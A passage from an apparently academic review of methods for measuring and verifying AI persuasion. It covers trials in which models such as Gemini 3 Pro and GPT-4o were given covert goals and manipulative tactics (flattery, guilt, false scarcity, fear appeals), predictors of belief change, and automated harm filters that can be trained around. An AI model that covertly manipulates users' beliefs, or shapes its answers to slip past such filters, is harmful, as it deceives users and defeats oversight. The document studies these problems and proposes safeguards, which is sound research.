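Revealing the study's design is riskier in a study of persuasion, because real participants usually don't know the design and knowing it could change their response. In *Strengthening Children's Advertising Defenses*, children warned about an advertisement's manipulative intent were more sceptical than unwarned children and wanted the product less. If a simulated user learns that the assistant has instructions to persuade her, the simulation estimates the effect on someone who has been warned. It could therefore understate the effect of covert influence, which is the kind a verifier most wants to detect.

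Gui and Toubia's wording partly avoids this because it says the customer does not know about the randomisation. But a model may not keep its own knowledge separate from the customer's. It may also act out a result it has read about. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave models a version of Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which other participants unanimously give an obviously wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B never followed the group when the prompt did not name the experiment, but did so 83% of the time when the prompt named it, compared with about 37% for people. Two Llama models hardly changed. Bose named a famous experiment and did not reveal a random assignment, so the result shows a danger of saying too much in a prompt rather than a fault in Gui and Toubia's method.

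Prices are also easier to disclose than messages. A range of prices reveals little about what the researcher hopes to find, but showing the model a slanted answer beside a neutral one may reveal the study's purpose. It seems better to tell the model only that the answer was chosen at random and so is no evidence about the reader. This would need testing against human results, especially since Ren and colleagues found that similar instructions often failed.

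Conversations make the task even harder. The model should use the user's own words as evidence about her and ignore only what the assistant's answer seems to imply about its reader. But in a simulated conversation, the model also writes the user's words. If a technical answer leads the model to have her mention marathon training in her first reply, that trait becomes part of the transcript and influences everything she says afterwards.

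### What a passed test does not prove

A negative control test can fail to detect a serious problem. Bots and colleagues list three reasons for a misleading null result: too little data, biases that cancel out, and a control that does not share enough of the outcome's sources of bias. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) add in *Negative controls* that a small bias in the control can accompany a large bias in the outcome.

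Suppose the researcher in the supplement example asks about a trait that 55% of athletes and 45% of others have. Under the technical answer, 52% of simulated participants would have it, and under the plain one, 48% would. The distance is 0.04, well below the 0.10 that chance can produce with 30 runs per message, yet the false effect on belief is 16 points. Lin and colleagues saw signs of this in the book task. For some models, demographic controls barely differed between conditions, but the estimated effect kept changing as the researchers added traits.

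A model's answers about a trait can also stay the same while its choices change. Ren and colleagues simulated an investor choosing between two funds and specified that the investor had no colour preference. Averaged over five models, the estimated effect of being risk-seeking on choosing the more volatile fund was 95 percentage points when that fund had a vivid colour label, and about 70 when the labels were swapped. Two models with large gaps of this kind still correctly reported no colour preference at least 97% of the time. Asking simulated participants about themselves would not have revealed the problem.

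Even if the simulated people are the same under both messages, the model may be wrong about how they respond. It could hold the share of athletes at 50% and still exaggerate how much a technical answer persuades them. Negative controls cannot detect this second kind of error, because it concerns belief itself. Gui and Toubia detected their simulated customers' wrong responses to prices only because they had asked real people the same question.

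## Human trials of AI influence and models that predict belief change

Researchers need data on human responses to test whether a model responds to messages as people do. Several recent trials have randomly assigned thousands of participants to talk with a persuasive AI or to a comparison group. These trials measure average effects on belief, and some researchers have used the same conversations to test models that predict how much each person's belief will change.

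### Google DeepMind's trial of Gemini 3 Pro

The trial by Akbulut and colleagues, published in March 2026, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant judged a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two fictitious supplements. In two of the three conditions, participants exchanged at least five messages with Gemini, which had a covert goal such as steering them towards the risky fund. Gemini was instructed to use manipulative tactics in one of these conditions, and not to deceive anyone or invent facts in the other. The control group read six of the one-sided cards instead.

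The main results count participants who crossed a threshold. A participant who was neutral or already leaned towards the goal counts as "strengthened" if she moved at least half of the remaining distance, for example from 60 to 80. A participant who leaned away from the goal counts as "flipped" if she crossed the midpoint, which takes more than 5 points for someone who starts at 45 and more than 40 for someone who starts at 10. The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of each outcome with Gemini divided by the odds with the cards.

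| Outcome | Gemini's instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | Manipulate | 1.46 | 4.76 | 1.04 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.39 | 3.53 | 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | Manipulate | 2.10 | 3.44 | 1.42 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.83 | 3.05 | 0.79 |
| Money committed | Manipulate | 1.25 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| | Covert goal only | 1.25 | 1.38 | 1.02 |

Gemini affected what people did with their money much less than what they said they believed. In the finance task, the share of people who strengthened their belief rose from 17% to 49% with the manipulative version, but the share who staked a real bonus on their strategy rose only from 52% to 62%. In the other two tasks, the effects on what people did with their money could have been due to chance.

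### How the cards decided the health result

The shares of participants whose belief strengthened give a different impression of Gemini than the odds ratios do. The odds ratios make it look very persuasive about investments and, when it had only a covert goal, counterproductive about supplements.

| | Policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, told to manipulate | 56% | 49% | 59% |
| Gemini, covert goal only | 55% | 42% | 50% |
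| Cards | 47% | 17% | 58% |

When given only a covert goal, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 50% of participants in the health task and 42% in the finance task. The odds ratio comparing Gemini with the cards is below 1 for health but 3.53 for finance, because the cards strengthened the beliefs of 58% of participants in the health task and only 17% in the finance task. Swapping the two card percentages would change the odds ratios to about 4.9 for health and about 0.5 for finance.

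Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards persuaded more people because they looked like reviews from a focus group, whereas the finance cards presented analysts' opinions. Gemini may also have been less convincing about health, where participants rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.1 for finance, and found it more repetitive. The tasks also differ in ways that make their percentages hard to compare. The trial did not give any group a neutral answer, which would have shown how much Gemini influenced people's choice of supplement.

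To reproduce the odds ratio of 0.73, a learned model would have to accurately predict the effects of both the cards and the Gemini conversations. If it predicted the effect of the conversations perfectly but underestimated that of the cards, its predictions could make Gemini appear more persuasive than the cards.

Outcomes in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons pooled the people who talked to Gemini with those who read the cards, so they don't show whether Gemini affected Indian participants differently. They show only that Indian participants changed their beliefs and took action at different rates in general. A predictive model could reproduce all 22 differences by learning how people in each country tend to answer.

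### Manipulative cues and their success

In the policy task, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one manipulative cue when it was instructed to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was not. The difference had little visible effect on belief. Beliefs strengthened in 56% and 55% of participants, respectively, and the shares whose beliefs flipped did not differ significantly either. The instruction to manipulate made Gemini strengthen beliefs more effectively in the finance and health tasks, but Akbulut and colleagues measured the frequency of cues only in the policy task, so it is unclear whether the cues were responsible.

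Participants changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on sources of information. These correlations are observational. If Gemini appealed to fear mainly with people who were already resisting, those appeals would correlate with failure to persuade even if they helped a little.

### Detecting manipulation and predicting belief change

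PUPPET, Shen and colleagues' study of AI advice, tested more directly whether one can tell from a conversation how far a belief moved. For example, participants who asked "Should I start investing?" exchanged five to ten messages with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, they rated the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial even when the risk is high.

Each of the 1,035 participants used one of six versions of the assistant, assigned at random. Four versions had a hidden incentive, either harmful or beneficial to the user, and could use tactics such as flattery, guilt or false scarcity. Two of these adapted their arguments to the participant's profile. The other two versions gave balanced advice, one with the profile and one without.

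Ratings moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in both directions, though the median change was close to zero. Participants whose assistant had a hidden harmful incentive had about twice the odds of moving towards the harmful belief, so the incentive seems to have had an effect.

Scores from existing tools for detecting manipulation correlated weakly or not at all with the size of belief changes. Shen and colleagues applied four such tools, which produced nine scores. A general rating of persuasiveness correlated at 0.14 with the size of the change, and the other eight scores correlated at between −0.05 and 0.04. This fits the DeepMind finding about cues, but it arises partly because the measure ignores direction. If manipulative and neutral conversations moved people equally far in different directions, even a perfect detector of manipulation would have zero correlation with the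 size of the change. The result shows that a detector cannot replace a measurement of belief, but it does not show that manipulation has no effect.

Shen and colleagues then had four language models predict the participant's second rating from the statement, the first rating and the whole conversation. The predicted changes in rating correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46.

GPT-4o did best, with a root-mean-square error of 19.98 points. The real changes had a standard deviation of 22.4, so the share of their variance that it explained was about

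1 − 19.98² / 22.4² = 0.20.

That is a fifth, or about a sixth if the spread is rounded down to 22. The result looks even weaker when compared with predicting that nobody will change, which gives an average error of 15.7 points, the average size of the change.

| Predictor | Correlation with real change | Average error in points |
|---|---|---|
| No change for anyone | none | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 14.3 |
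| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 15.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 15.6 |

Only GPT-4o was clearly more accurate than a prediction of no change, and the improvement was less than 10%. The models predicted who would change and in which direction with some success, but they often got the amount wrong. Adding the participant's age, personality, moral values and other traits to the input changed the correlations by at most 0.04. All four models are now well behind the best available, and Shen and colleagues present the results as a starting point for later work.

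### Where the correlation could come from

Some of the models' accuracy may come from the first rating. Someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise, and unusually high or low ratings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even if nothing happens in between. Suppose the first and second ratings have the same spread and correlate at 0.7. The first rating alone then predicts the change with a correlation of

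√((1 − 0.7) / 2) ≈ 0.39,

which is within the range of the four language models. The 0.7 is only an illustration, and Shen and colleagues do not report how well the first rating does by itself. Without that comparison, it is hard to say how much the models learned from the conversations.

The user's own replies also help predict her second rating. A reply such as "that makes sense, I'll open an account tonight" largely reveals what that rating will be. In a later trial with a similar agent, participants who showed no resistance in a larger share of their messages also moved further towards the agent's goal, with a correlation of 0.28.

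A verifier could reasonably use such replies to judge whether a belief changed, but they make it harder to estimate what the user would have believed otherwise, as the record of earlier choices did with Centaur. If the analyst replaces only the assistant's messages with neutral ones, the predictor's input still includes the user's agreement to open an account, although nobody has suggested it. Removing the replies avoids the contradiction but also removes evidence that may have made the predictor accurate.

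### Whether the predictors get the differences between conditions right

An analyst can use the balanced versions of the assistant in PUPPET to test predictions of the average Y(0), the belief people would hold without the manipulation. The analyst can calculate the difference in average belief change between the manipulative and balanced groups, then check whether the predicted averages differ by the same amount.

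A predictor can correlate well with belief change within each group and still misestimate the difference between groups. Suppose that beliefs rise by 8 points on average with a harmful assistant and 2 points with a balanced one. A predictor could rank people correctly within each group but predict an average rise of 5 points in both. Its correlations within each group would be high, but it would estimate the effect of the harmful assistant relative to the balanced one as zero instead of 6 points.

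Shen and colleagues report correlations and absolute errors for each condition, but not the average real and predicted changes needed for this test. Others could calculate these averages from the public data. For three of the four models, the size of the errors did not differ significantly between conditions. This is little reassurance, because the predictor in the example is on average 3 points too low in one group and 3 points too high in the other, and a comparison of error sizes could easily miss that.

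Llama was the exception. It made larger errors when the assistant had a harmful incentive, because it predicted too much change. A verifier who relied on it would probably overestimate the effect of a harmful incentive compared with a beneficial one.

The correlations varied between conditions. GPT-4o reached 0.54 when the assistant had a harmful incentive and used the profile, while all four models did worst, at 0.18 to 0.34, when the assistant had a beneficial incentive and used the profile. Shen and colleagues suggest that overt manipulation makes belief change easier to predict, but the pattern might instead reflect how much people's changes varied. A well-calibrated predictor with an error of 20 points would have a correlation of about 0.55 if the real changes had a standard deviation of 24 points, but only 0.30 if the standard deviation were 21.

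### Warning users during the conversation

The trial in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (October 2026) varied what users knew about an agent and kept the agent the same. All 488 American participants talked to an AI with a harmful hidden goal, and a random half saw warnings. After the agent's third reply, a notice told this half that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags then marked each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and participants could open an explanation of the tactic and the incentive behind it. The tags came from the agent's own plan for each reply, because a classifier that read only the text had proved unreliable.

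Belief in the harmful statement rose by 15.3 points on average without the warnings and by 3.3 points with them. The 12-point difference is a sound estimate of the warnings' effect, give or take about 4 points.

The 15.3-point rise does not isolate the effect of the manipulation, because no participants talked to a neutral agent for comparison. Participants also discussed statements to which they had given some of their lowest ratings, and such ratings would probably have risen somewhat when asked for again, even without manipulation. The warnings reduced belief change by a reported 78%, but the share of the manipulation's effect they removed depends on how much ratings would have changed without it, which is unknown. If ratings would have risen by 3.3 points, the warnings removed the whole effect. If ratings would have fallen by 2 points, the warnings removed 12 of 17.3 points, or 69%.

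This contrast would be difficult for a learned model to reproduce, because the agent had the same instructions in both groups. The agent backed off when users resisted, so its later messages may have differed somewhat, but a predictor given only the agent's messages would probably make similar predictions for both groups. The users' replies would not always reveal the warning either. Among people who saw the warnings, about 40% of messages offered no resistance, and fewer than 5% challenged the agent's motives. A Bayesian observer model could represent the warning directly by reducing the weight the user gives to the agent's reports, but the modeller would need data to estimate the size of that reduction.

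### A predictor that chose the replies

A stricter test of a predictor is to act on its predictions and see whether beliefs change as a result. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run as part of a trial with 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict belief change from the dialogue so far. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the predictor selected the one it predicted would persuade the participant most. The researchers randomly chose which participants received selected replies.

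When the persuader was an open Llama model, using the predictor to select replies increased the persuader's effect by 2.32 points. This is better evidence of counterfactual validity than any of the PUPPET correlations. The predictor had to compare possible replies to the same person at the same moment, and it could not use her reaction because she had not yet seen the reply. Its training data were also less prone to confounding than ordinary logs, because GPT-4o's replies depended only on its instructions, the conversation so far and chance.

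However, the experiment tested whether the predictor could identify more persuasive replies, not whether it could accurately estimate how persuasive they were. The gains were also smaller when the persuader was a model that a leading company had already trained extensively. They were −0.08 points in one study (indistinguishable from zero) and 0.80 in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that such models' replies were too similar to leave much to choose from, so the predictor may not have been worse at judging them.

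Selection also led the Llama models to make 1.15 more factual claims per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The predictor may partly have learned that more claims persuade more people. But across the trial's prompts, each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The extra claims would therefore explain only about 0.35 of the 2.32 points, so the predictor had probably learned something else as well.

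### Contrasts that a learned model would have to reproduce

A model's predictions can be checked against the many differences between randomly assigned conditions in a large trial. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), several AI systems and groups of human persuaders, including champions of international debating competitions, tried to change people's views on British policies. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The table combines results from this trial and the one in 2025.

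| Contrast | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| A prompt to provide facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt to persuade | 2.3 |
| Adapting arguments to the person instead of using general ones | 0.4 |
| AI instead of elite debaters | 4.6 |
| AI at full speed and length instead of AI limited to human speed and length | 4.2 |

All of these differences are below 5 points. A predictor that is wrong by 20 points about individuals could still be usable, because such errors can cancel out in an average over thousands of people. But a predictor that overrated long messages by a few points would get the last row badly wrong.

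A model that did little more than count claims could also look accurate on many of these contrasts. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. Across 13 conditions in the 2026 trial, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. However, such a model could not predict what happens when a user receives a warning.

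Claim counts would also be a poor guide to behaviour. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with an AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But across the models and strategies tested, the effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated. Prompts that emphasised information had relatively large effects on attitudes but not on behaviour. In the climate experiment, simulated participants' behaviour matched their beliefs too closely, so a simulation of this trial would probably misrank the strategies' effects on petition signing.

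### What remains after weeks or months

PUPPET and the DeepMind and DISARM trials measured belief soon after the conversation. In the 2026 trial, Hackenburg and colleagues also recontacted participants after 5 to 10 months, and 2,782 rated their attitudes again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 trial, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

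In a separate test with real money, participants in the 2026 trial could donate some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control conversation, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

A much smaller study, *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), measured how far moral judgements shifted towards a chatbot's position. The average shift rose from 0.087 on the study's index right after the conversation to 0.158 two weeks later. In the comparison with a neutral chatbot, the average shift also rose, from −0.020 to 0.030. The difference between the two therefore rose only from 0.107 to 0.128, and with about 50 participants, an increase of that size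 could easily be chance.

A predictor trained on ratings from the end of a conversation learns nothing about how quickly the effect fades. Even a perfect prediction of the AI's immediate effect, 12.9 points, would be almost seven times the effect measured months later. A limit on influence therefore has to specify when to measure belief as well as what baseline to use. For example, the effect of these conversations would exceed a 5-point limit if measured on the day, but not at the follow-up.

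## Experimental designs that would test and correct a learned model

Researchers designed most trials of persuasive AI to measure how much an AI persuades people, so these trials test learned models only incidentally. A trial designed to test a learned model would compare the differences the model predicts between conditions with the differences found under random assignment. The same human data can also correct the model's estimates, but the correction is guaranteed only for messages that people in the trial received.

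### The claim and the comparison groups

The trial needs a claim that its results could contradict. For the supplement, the claim might be that the model predicts the average effect of an assistant's answers on American adults, relative to a neutral answer from the same assistant, to within 2 points out of 100, both on the same day and four weeks later. A claim about a different baseline, population or date may need a different trial.

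The experimenter then randomly assigns participants to three groups. One group talks to an assistant that gives one of the answers under test, another has a neutral conversation about the supplement of roughly the same length, and the third gets no message. Suppose their final ratings average 58, 53 and 50. The slant of the answer added 5 points, and having a conversation about the supplement added 3. A model that predicts 58, 58 and 50 gets the total effect of 8 points right but implies that the slant had no effect. A trial without the neutral group would not detect this mistake.

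### Measuring belief

Participants rate the claim before the conversation, just after it and some weeks later. The first rating makes the comparison between groups more precise, but it may also influence the later ratings. Researchers can check this by skipping the first rating for a random quarter of participants and seeing whether the conversation has the same effect on them.

The last rating is the hardest to collect. If a pushy answer makes people less willing to return, the groups that return are no longer comparable. Filling in the missing ratings with extreme values, as Manski did, gives valid limits, but with 30% of ratings missing, each group's average could lie anywhere in a range of 30 points, so it is worth spending money to get people to come back.

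Participants may also report the belief they think the researchers want. *Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) includes these "demand effects" among the confounds such studies must deal with. A World Bank blog post lists several safeguards. Researchers can delay the follow-up, or have a different organisation run it for an apparently unrelated reason. They can ask participants what they thought the study was about. They can also use list randomisation, in which half the participants say how many of four statements they agree with, and the other half do the same for those four plus a sensitive one. The difference between the average counts is the share who agree with the sensitive statement, and no participant has to reveal an individual answer.

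A delay alone cannot show whether a smaller effect a month later means that the belief faded or that people were only being polite on the day. Sending a disguised survey to a random half of participants, and an open one to the rest at the same time, would distinguish these explanations. The distinction also matters for the model, because a model fitted to polite answers will learn to predict what people say to be polite rather than what they believe.

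If a language model infers beliefs from what participants write, instead of asking them for ratings, it can get the direction of a message's effect wrong when the message also changes how people write. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example about automated grading of AI replies, and the same arithmetic applies to beliefs. Suppose that 65% of people believe a claim after the message and 63% after the neutral conversation, and that the model normally classifies 90% of believers and 95% of non-believers correctly. If the message changes people's writing so that the model correctly classifies only 87% of believers in that group, the estimated effect will be a fall of 0.25 percentage points instead of the true rise of 2. Grading more transcripts would make this estimate more precise but would not correct it.

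### Registering predictions and holding out kinds of message

Before anyone sees the results, the researchers fix the version of the model and its prompt, and publicly register a predicted effect and a range for each message, subgroup and date. The model may use people's traits and first ratings, but not their replies during the conversation, because those are partly effects of the message. In a conversation, the assistant's later replies depend on what the user writes, so the model predicts the effect of an assistant with certain instructions rather than the effect of a fixed text.

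The researchers should also register simple baselines, such as predicting no effect, predicting the average effect from past trials, or counting factual claims. A learned model that can't predict effects more accurately than these baselines adds nothing to a verifier's knowledge of effects, however well it predicts individual ratings.

The test messages should include kinds of message that are absent from the model's training data. If those data contain statistics and expert opinions, the trial might add personal stories, flattery and appeals to fear. Holding out only people, as in Centaur's main test, tests how well the model predicts new readers' responses to familiar material.

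A learned model needs a separate score for each kind of message, because pooling the results can mislead. Schultzberg shows this in a study of when a company can release a change to an AI product because an automated score has improved, without first trying the change on users. In a version of the example adapted to messages, half are mild and half are strong. Predicted and real effects both average −3 for mild messages and +3 for strong ones. Within each kind, the two vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1 and are unrelated to each other. The correlation between predicted and real effects across all the messages is still 0.9, because the model distinguishes strong messages from mild ones, but its predictions don't help identify the more persuasive of two mild messages.

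### Scoring effects against the noise in the trial

The score should use differences between groups, because choosing a model for its fit to individual answers can make its estimated effects worse. The trial's estimates contain sampling error, so even a perfect model's predictions will differ from them. If each measured effect has a standard error of 0.7 points, a perfect model would show an average squared gap of about 0.5 (0.7²) between predicted and measured effects. An observed average squared gap of 1.5 therefore implies that the model's own typical error is about √(1.5 − 0.5), or 1 point.

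Noise also weakens correlations. In Schultzberg's main example, the automated score explains 60% of the variation in the real effects of product changes. But only 80% of the variation in measured scores and 50% of the variation in measured effects is real, so the score appears to explain 0.8 × 0.5 × 60% = 24%. A verifier who ignored this would reject a useful model. Schultzberg recommends subtracting the known sampling variance before calculating the relationship. In simulations with 200 product changes, this removed most of the bias, but the corrected figures varied more between datasets.

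Scoring whether the model predicts the correct sign is useful only for messages whose measured effect is clearly different from zero, because the sign of the other measured effects may be due to chance.

The calibration slope shows whether predicted effects have the right scale. To estimate it, the analyst regresses measured effects on predicted ones, as Vivalt did with forecasts. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is 0, the predictions are right on average, whatever the size of the predicted effect. The same regression within subgroups can reveal that a model is accurate for enthusiasts but wrong about sceptics.

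### How many people the trial needs

For a comparison of two groups, the usual formula for the number of people in each is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation)² / (difference)².

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If ratings have a standard deviation of 22 points and the difference is 2 points, *n* is 2 × 7.84 × 484 / 4, or about 1,900.

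Adjusting for earlier answers reduces the required sample size in proportion to the variance they explain. If they explain half, 950 people per group are enough. That requires a correlation of about 0.71 between earlier and later ratings, which is plausible when people rate the same claim twice in half an hour but less so after a month. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of eight large social experiments in which adjusting for participants' traits cut the variance by a median of about 25%. With that reduction, each group needs 1,425 people.

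A trial of ten messages has twelve groups, including one that gets a neutral message and one that gets no message. It needs 22,800 people, or 11,400 if the analysis adjusts for earlier answers and they explain half the variance. At an assumed $4 per person, that is about $91,000 or $46,000, before the cost of the follow-up. If 40% of participants don't return, each group has to start with almost 3,200 people to end with 1,900.

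Showing that an effect differs by 2 points between enthusiasts and sceptics, in a sample split evenly between them, takes 7,600 people per group, four times as many as detecting an overall effect of 2 points. Failing to detect an effect is also not enough to show that a message is harmless. With 1,900 people per group, the margin of error is 1.4 points, so the measured effect would have to be below 0.6 points to rule out a real one of 2 points.

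To find out whether the model is right about a kind of message, it is better to test many messages on a few people each. Suppose 20,000 people read either 10 messages (2,000 readers each) or 200 messages (100 readers each), and a large neutral group serves as the comparison for all of them. Sampling error affects the calibration slope equally in both designs. But the model will also misjudge some messages for reasons specific to those messages, and these errors average out better over 200 messages than over 10. If predicted effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the model's errors on individual messages have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the slope is about 0.17 with 200 messages and 0.35 with 10. However, the 200-message design gives hardly any information about any one message.

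### Which features of a text do the work

A model may predict a message's effect correctly for the wrong reason, for example by counting claims when the real cause is a confident tone. Researchers can test for this by varying several features of the message independently. Four features with two settings each, such as long or short, confident or not, with or without cited studies, and with or without a personal story, give 16 versions. If 3,800 people each read one version at random, about 1,900 see a personal story and about 1,900 don't, and every other feature splits the sample the same way. Each of the four comparisons therefore uses the whole sample. Testing whether two features reinforce each other takes a larger sample, as does comparing subgroups.

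It is hard to change one feature of a text and nothing else. Adding a story makes the answer longer, and removing a citation may make it sound less confident. Li and Ji removed or reversed the arguments in climate messages, and partly dealt with this problem by also testing a paraphrase that kept each argument. Any change the paraphrase causes is due to wording alone, so it serves as a control. They gave these versions only to language models, whose estimates for action followed no consistent direction. Giving the same versions to people would show whether human behaviour is any more consistent.

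### Randomisation in a deployed assistant

To learn about people who come with their own questions, a developer has to randomise within the product.

In a random holdout, a small share of users keeps a baseline version of the assistant for months while everyone else gets the new one. Comparing the two groups shows the accumulated effect of the change, including any adjustment users make as they learn what the assistant is like. The developer must invite everyone in both groups to take the same survey, whether or not they used the assistant, since users who liked the answers are probably more likely to respond.

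A developer can randomise encouragement to use an optional feature instead of randomising the feature itself. Suppose a random half of users see a suggestion to ask the assistant about health products. In that half, 50% ask, compared with 30% of the others, and belief in the supplement averages 52 instead of 50. The 2-point difference is due to the extra 20% of users who asked because of the suggestion, so the effect on them is 2 / 0.2 = 10 points. The encouragement acts as an instrument and needs the same assumptions as the server fault in the earlier example, except that the developer knows the encouragement was random. To detect a 2-point effect on users who respond to the encouragement, the developer must detect a 0.4-point difference between the groups, which takes 25 times as many users as a direct comparison, or about 47,500 per group.

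A developer can also randomise repeatedly within a conversation. At each turn, the system writes a neutral and a slanted reply, picks one at random and records the probability of picking it. If users answer a one-question rating after some of the turns, the developer can estimate the effect of a single reply, given everything said so far. One conversation provides several comparisons, which test a learned model especially well because the model has to predict how the same sort of user at the same point would respond to either reply.

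The effect of a whole conversation is harder to estimate from such data, because each reply changes what the user says next. If each of five replies has an even chance of being neutral, only one conversation in 32 is neutral throughout. To estimate what users would believe after a completely neutral conversation, an analyst must either rely on those few or model how the effects of separate replies combine. A simpler approach is to also randomise some users to an assistant that is always neutral.

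### Messages that the model has passed as harmless

A verifier with a reasonably good model would use it as a filter, releasing answers the model rated harmless and sending doubtful ones to a human trial. The dangerous errors would then be among the released answers, which had not been tested in a trial.

Suppose the real effects of an assistant's answers average 3 points with a standard deviation of 2, and the model's estimates have random errors that average zero and also have a standard deviation of 2. If both follow a bell curve, the answers that the model rates at exactly zero have an average real effect of 1.5 points. An estimate can be low because the answer has a mild effect or because the model has underestimated it, and a selection of low estimates includes both kinds of answer. The average error across all answers would not show this bias, because it would still be zero. The calibration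 slope would be 0.5, which would indicate a problem, but the slope for ordinary answers need not hold for the lowest-rated ones.

The problem gets worse if the developer trains the assistant to write answers that the model rates harmless. Training then favours any form of influence that the model misses, so the model's past accuracy is no longer a guide to its current accuracy. Schultzberg simulated a similar failure in product testing. The company released changes with high automated scores, dropped those with low scores and tested the rest in experiments on users, under a rule meant to keep harmful changes below 10% of releases. Partway through, very high scores stopped corresponding to real improvements, as they might if developers learned to raise the score without improving the product. The harmful share of releases rose to 31%. Monitoring the experiments on changes with middling scores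 detected the failure in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran experiments on a random 40% of the changes it was releasing, monitoring detected the failure in 96% of simulations.

Schultzberg also proves that no statistical test can work without such audits, because the data from the middling cases are compatible with any failure rate among the releases. For a verifier, this means every answer the model passes must have a known chance of going into a human trial.

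Recruiting 1,900 people for each passed answer is impractical, so the verifier can instead give each of 1,900 people a different passed answer, drawn at random, and compare them with 1,900 who get the neutral one. This measures the average effect of passed answers, but it can miss rare, serious failures. If one passed answer in 50 moves belief by 20 points and the others do nothing, the average effect is 0.4 points, far too small to detect. The verifier can sample more heavily where a mistake would do the most damage, or where a different model's predictions differ from the filter's, and then weight the results so that they represent all passed answers. The verifier can also test any suspicious group of answers in a separate, larger trial.

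### Messages that researchers should not test

A verifier most needs evidence about messages that could do serious harm, but researchers should not expose people to such messages. For example, they should not randomise participants to an answer that might persuade them to stop taking a prescribed drug. Trials therefore use substitutes, such as the fictitious supplements in Google DeepMind's study, or claims that would do little harm if people were wrong about them. They also usually exclude the people most at risk. Even if a model is accurate on these substitutes, the trial cannot check whether it is also accurate for real drugs and vulnerable users.

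Telling participants the truth afterwards limits the harm of a false claim, but if researchers do this the same day, a follow-up weeks later measures the combined effect of the message and the correction. Waiting until after the follow-up leaves participants misled in the meantime. It seems reasonable to delay the correction only for claims that participants have no occasion to act on, such as claims about a product that doesn't exist.

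When a suspect answer is already in use, researchers can randomly assign some users to get an improved answer while the rest get the existing one, so the trial exposes nobody to more risk than before. But once there is good reason to think the existing answer does harm, the developer should replace it for everyone, which ends the comparison.

Simulation is most attractive where human trials are unethical, but in those settings there are no human results to show when a simulation is wrong. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues cite proposals to use simulated participants for hard-to-study settings, including riskier versions of the Stanford prison experiment.

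### Correcting a simulation with human answers

Hullman and colleagues contrast two ways of using simulated participants. In what they call heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated answers resemble human ones in some cases, then trust the simulation in related cases. Hullman and colleagues argue that this can't guarantee correct estimates. In statistical calibration, researchers use people's answers to measure the simulation's error and subtract it.

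Suppose a researcher has descriptions of 10,000 people and has a model simulate all of them with both the real answer about the supplement and the neutral one. The simulated effect is 8 points. A random 1,000 of these people also take part in a real trial. For them, the simulated effect is 7 points and the observed effect is 3. The corrected estimate is

simulated effect for everyone + (observed effect − simulated effect in the human subsample) = 8 + (3 − 7) = 4.

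The researcher can also write this sum as 3 + (8 − 7), starting from the human result of 3 points and adding 1 because the model predicts slightly less persuasion among the 1,000 people in the trial than among the full 10,000.

The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. Because the subsample was chosen at random, its simulated effect would average 8 over many repetitions, the same as the simulated effect for everyone. The two simulated terms therefore cancel on average and leave the observed effect, which is unbiased because the trial was randomised. This holds for the average effect of these two answers in this population, provided that the simulated people come from the same population as the human participants and the model was not trained on the participants' answers. Any one corrected estimate can still be some way from the true effect, because unbiasedness describes the average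 over many possible trials.

In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, van Loon and Kanopka extend this idea to a family of estimators for trials that have predictions for all participants but recorded outcomes for only some. They also provide software for dividing a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions.

A poor model can't bias the corrected estimate, but it can make it noisier. Arbour and colleagues show that the full correction helps only if the predictions correlate with people's real answers at more than 0.5 within each group, assuming that both have the same spread. Multiplying the adjustment by a weight estimated from the data solves this problem. With a weight of 0.3, the supplement estimate becomes 3 + 0.3 × (8 − 7) = 3.3. If the predictions carry no information, the weight shrinks towards zero and the estimate approaches the human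 result. They point out that ordinary regression applies such a weight automatically when the predictions are included as one more trait of each participant. The variance then falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation, so with a correlation of 0.4, a study needs 16% fewer participants for the same precision.

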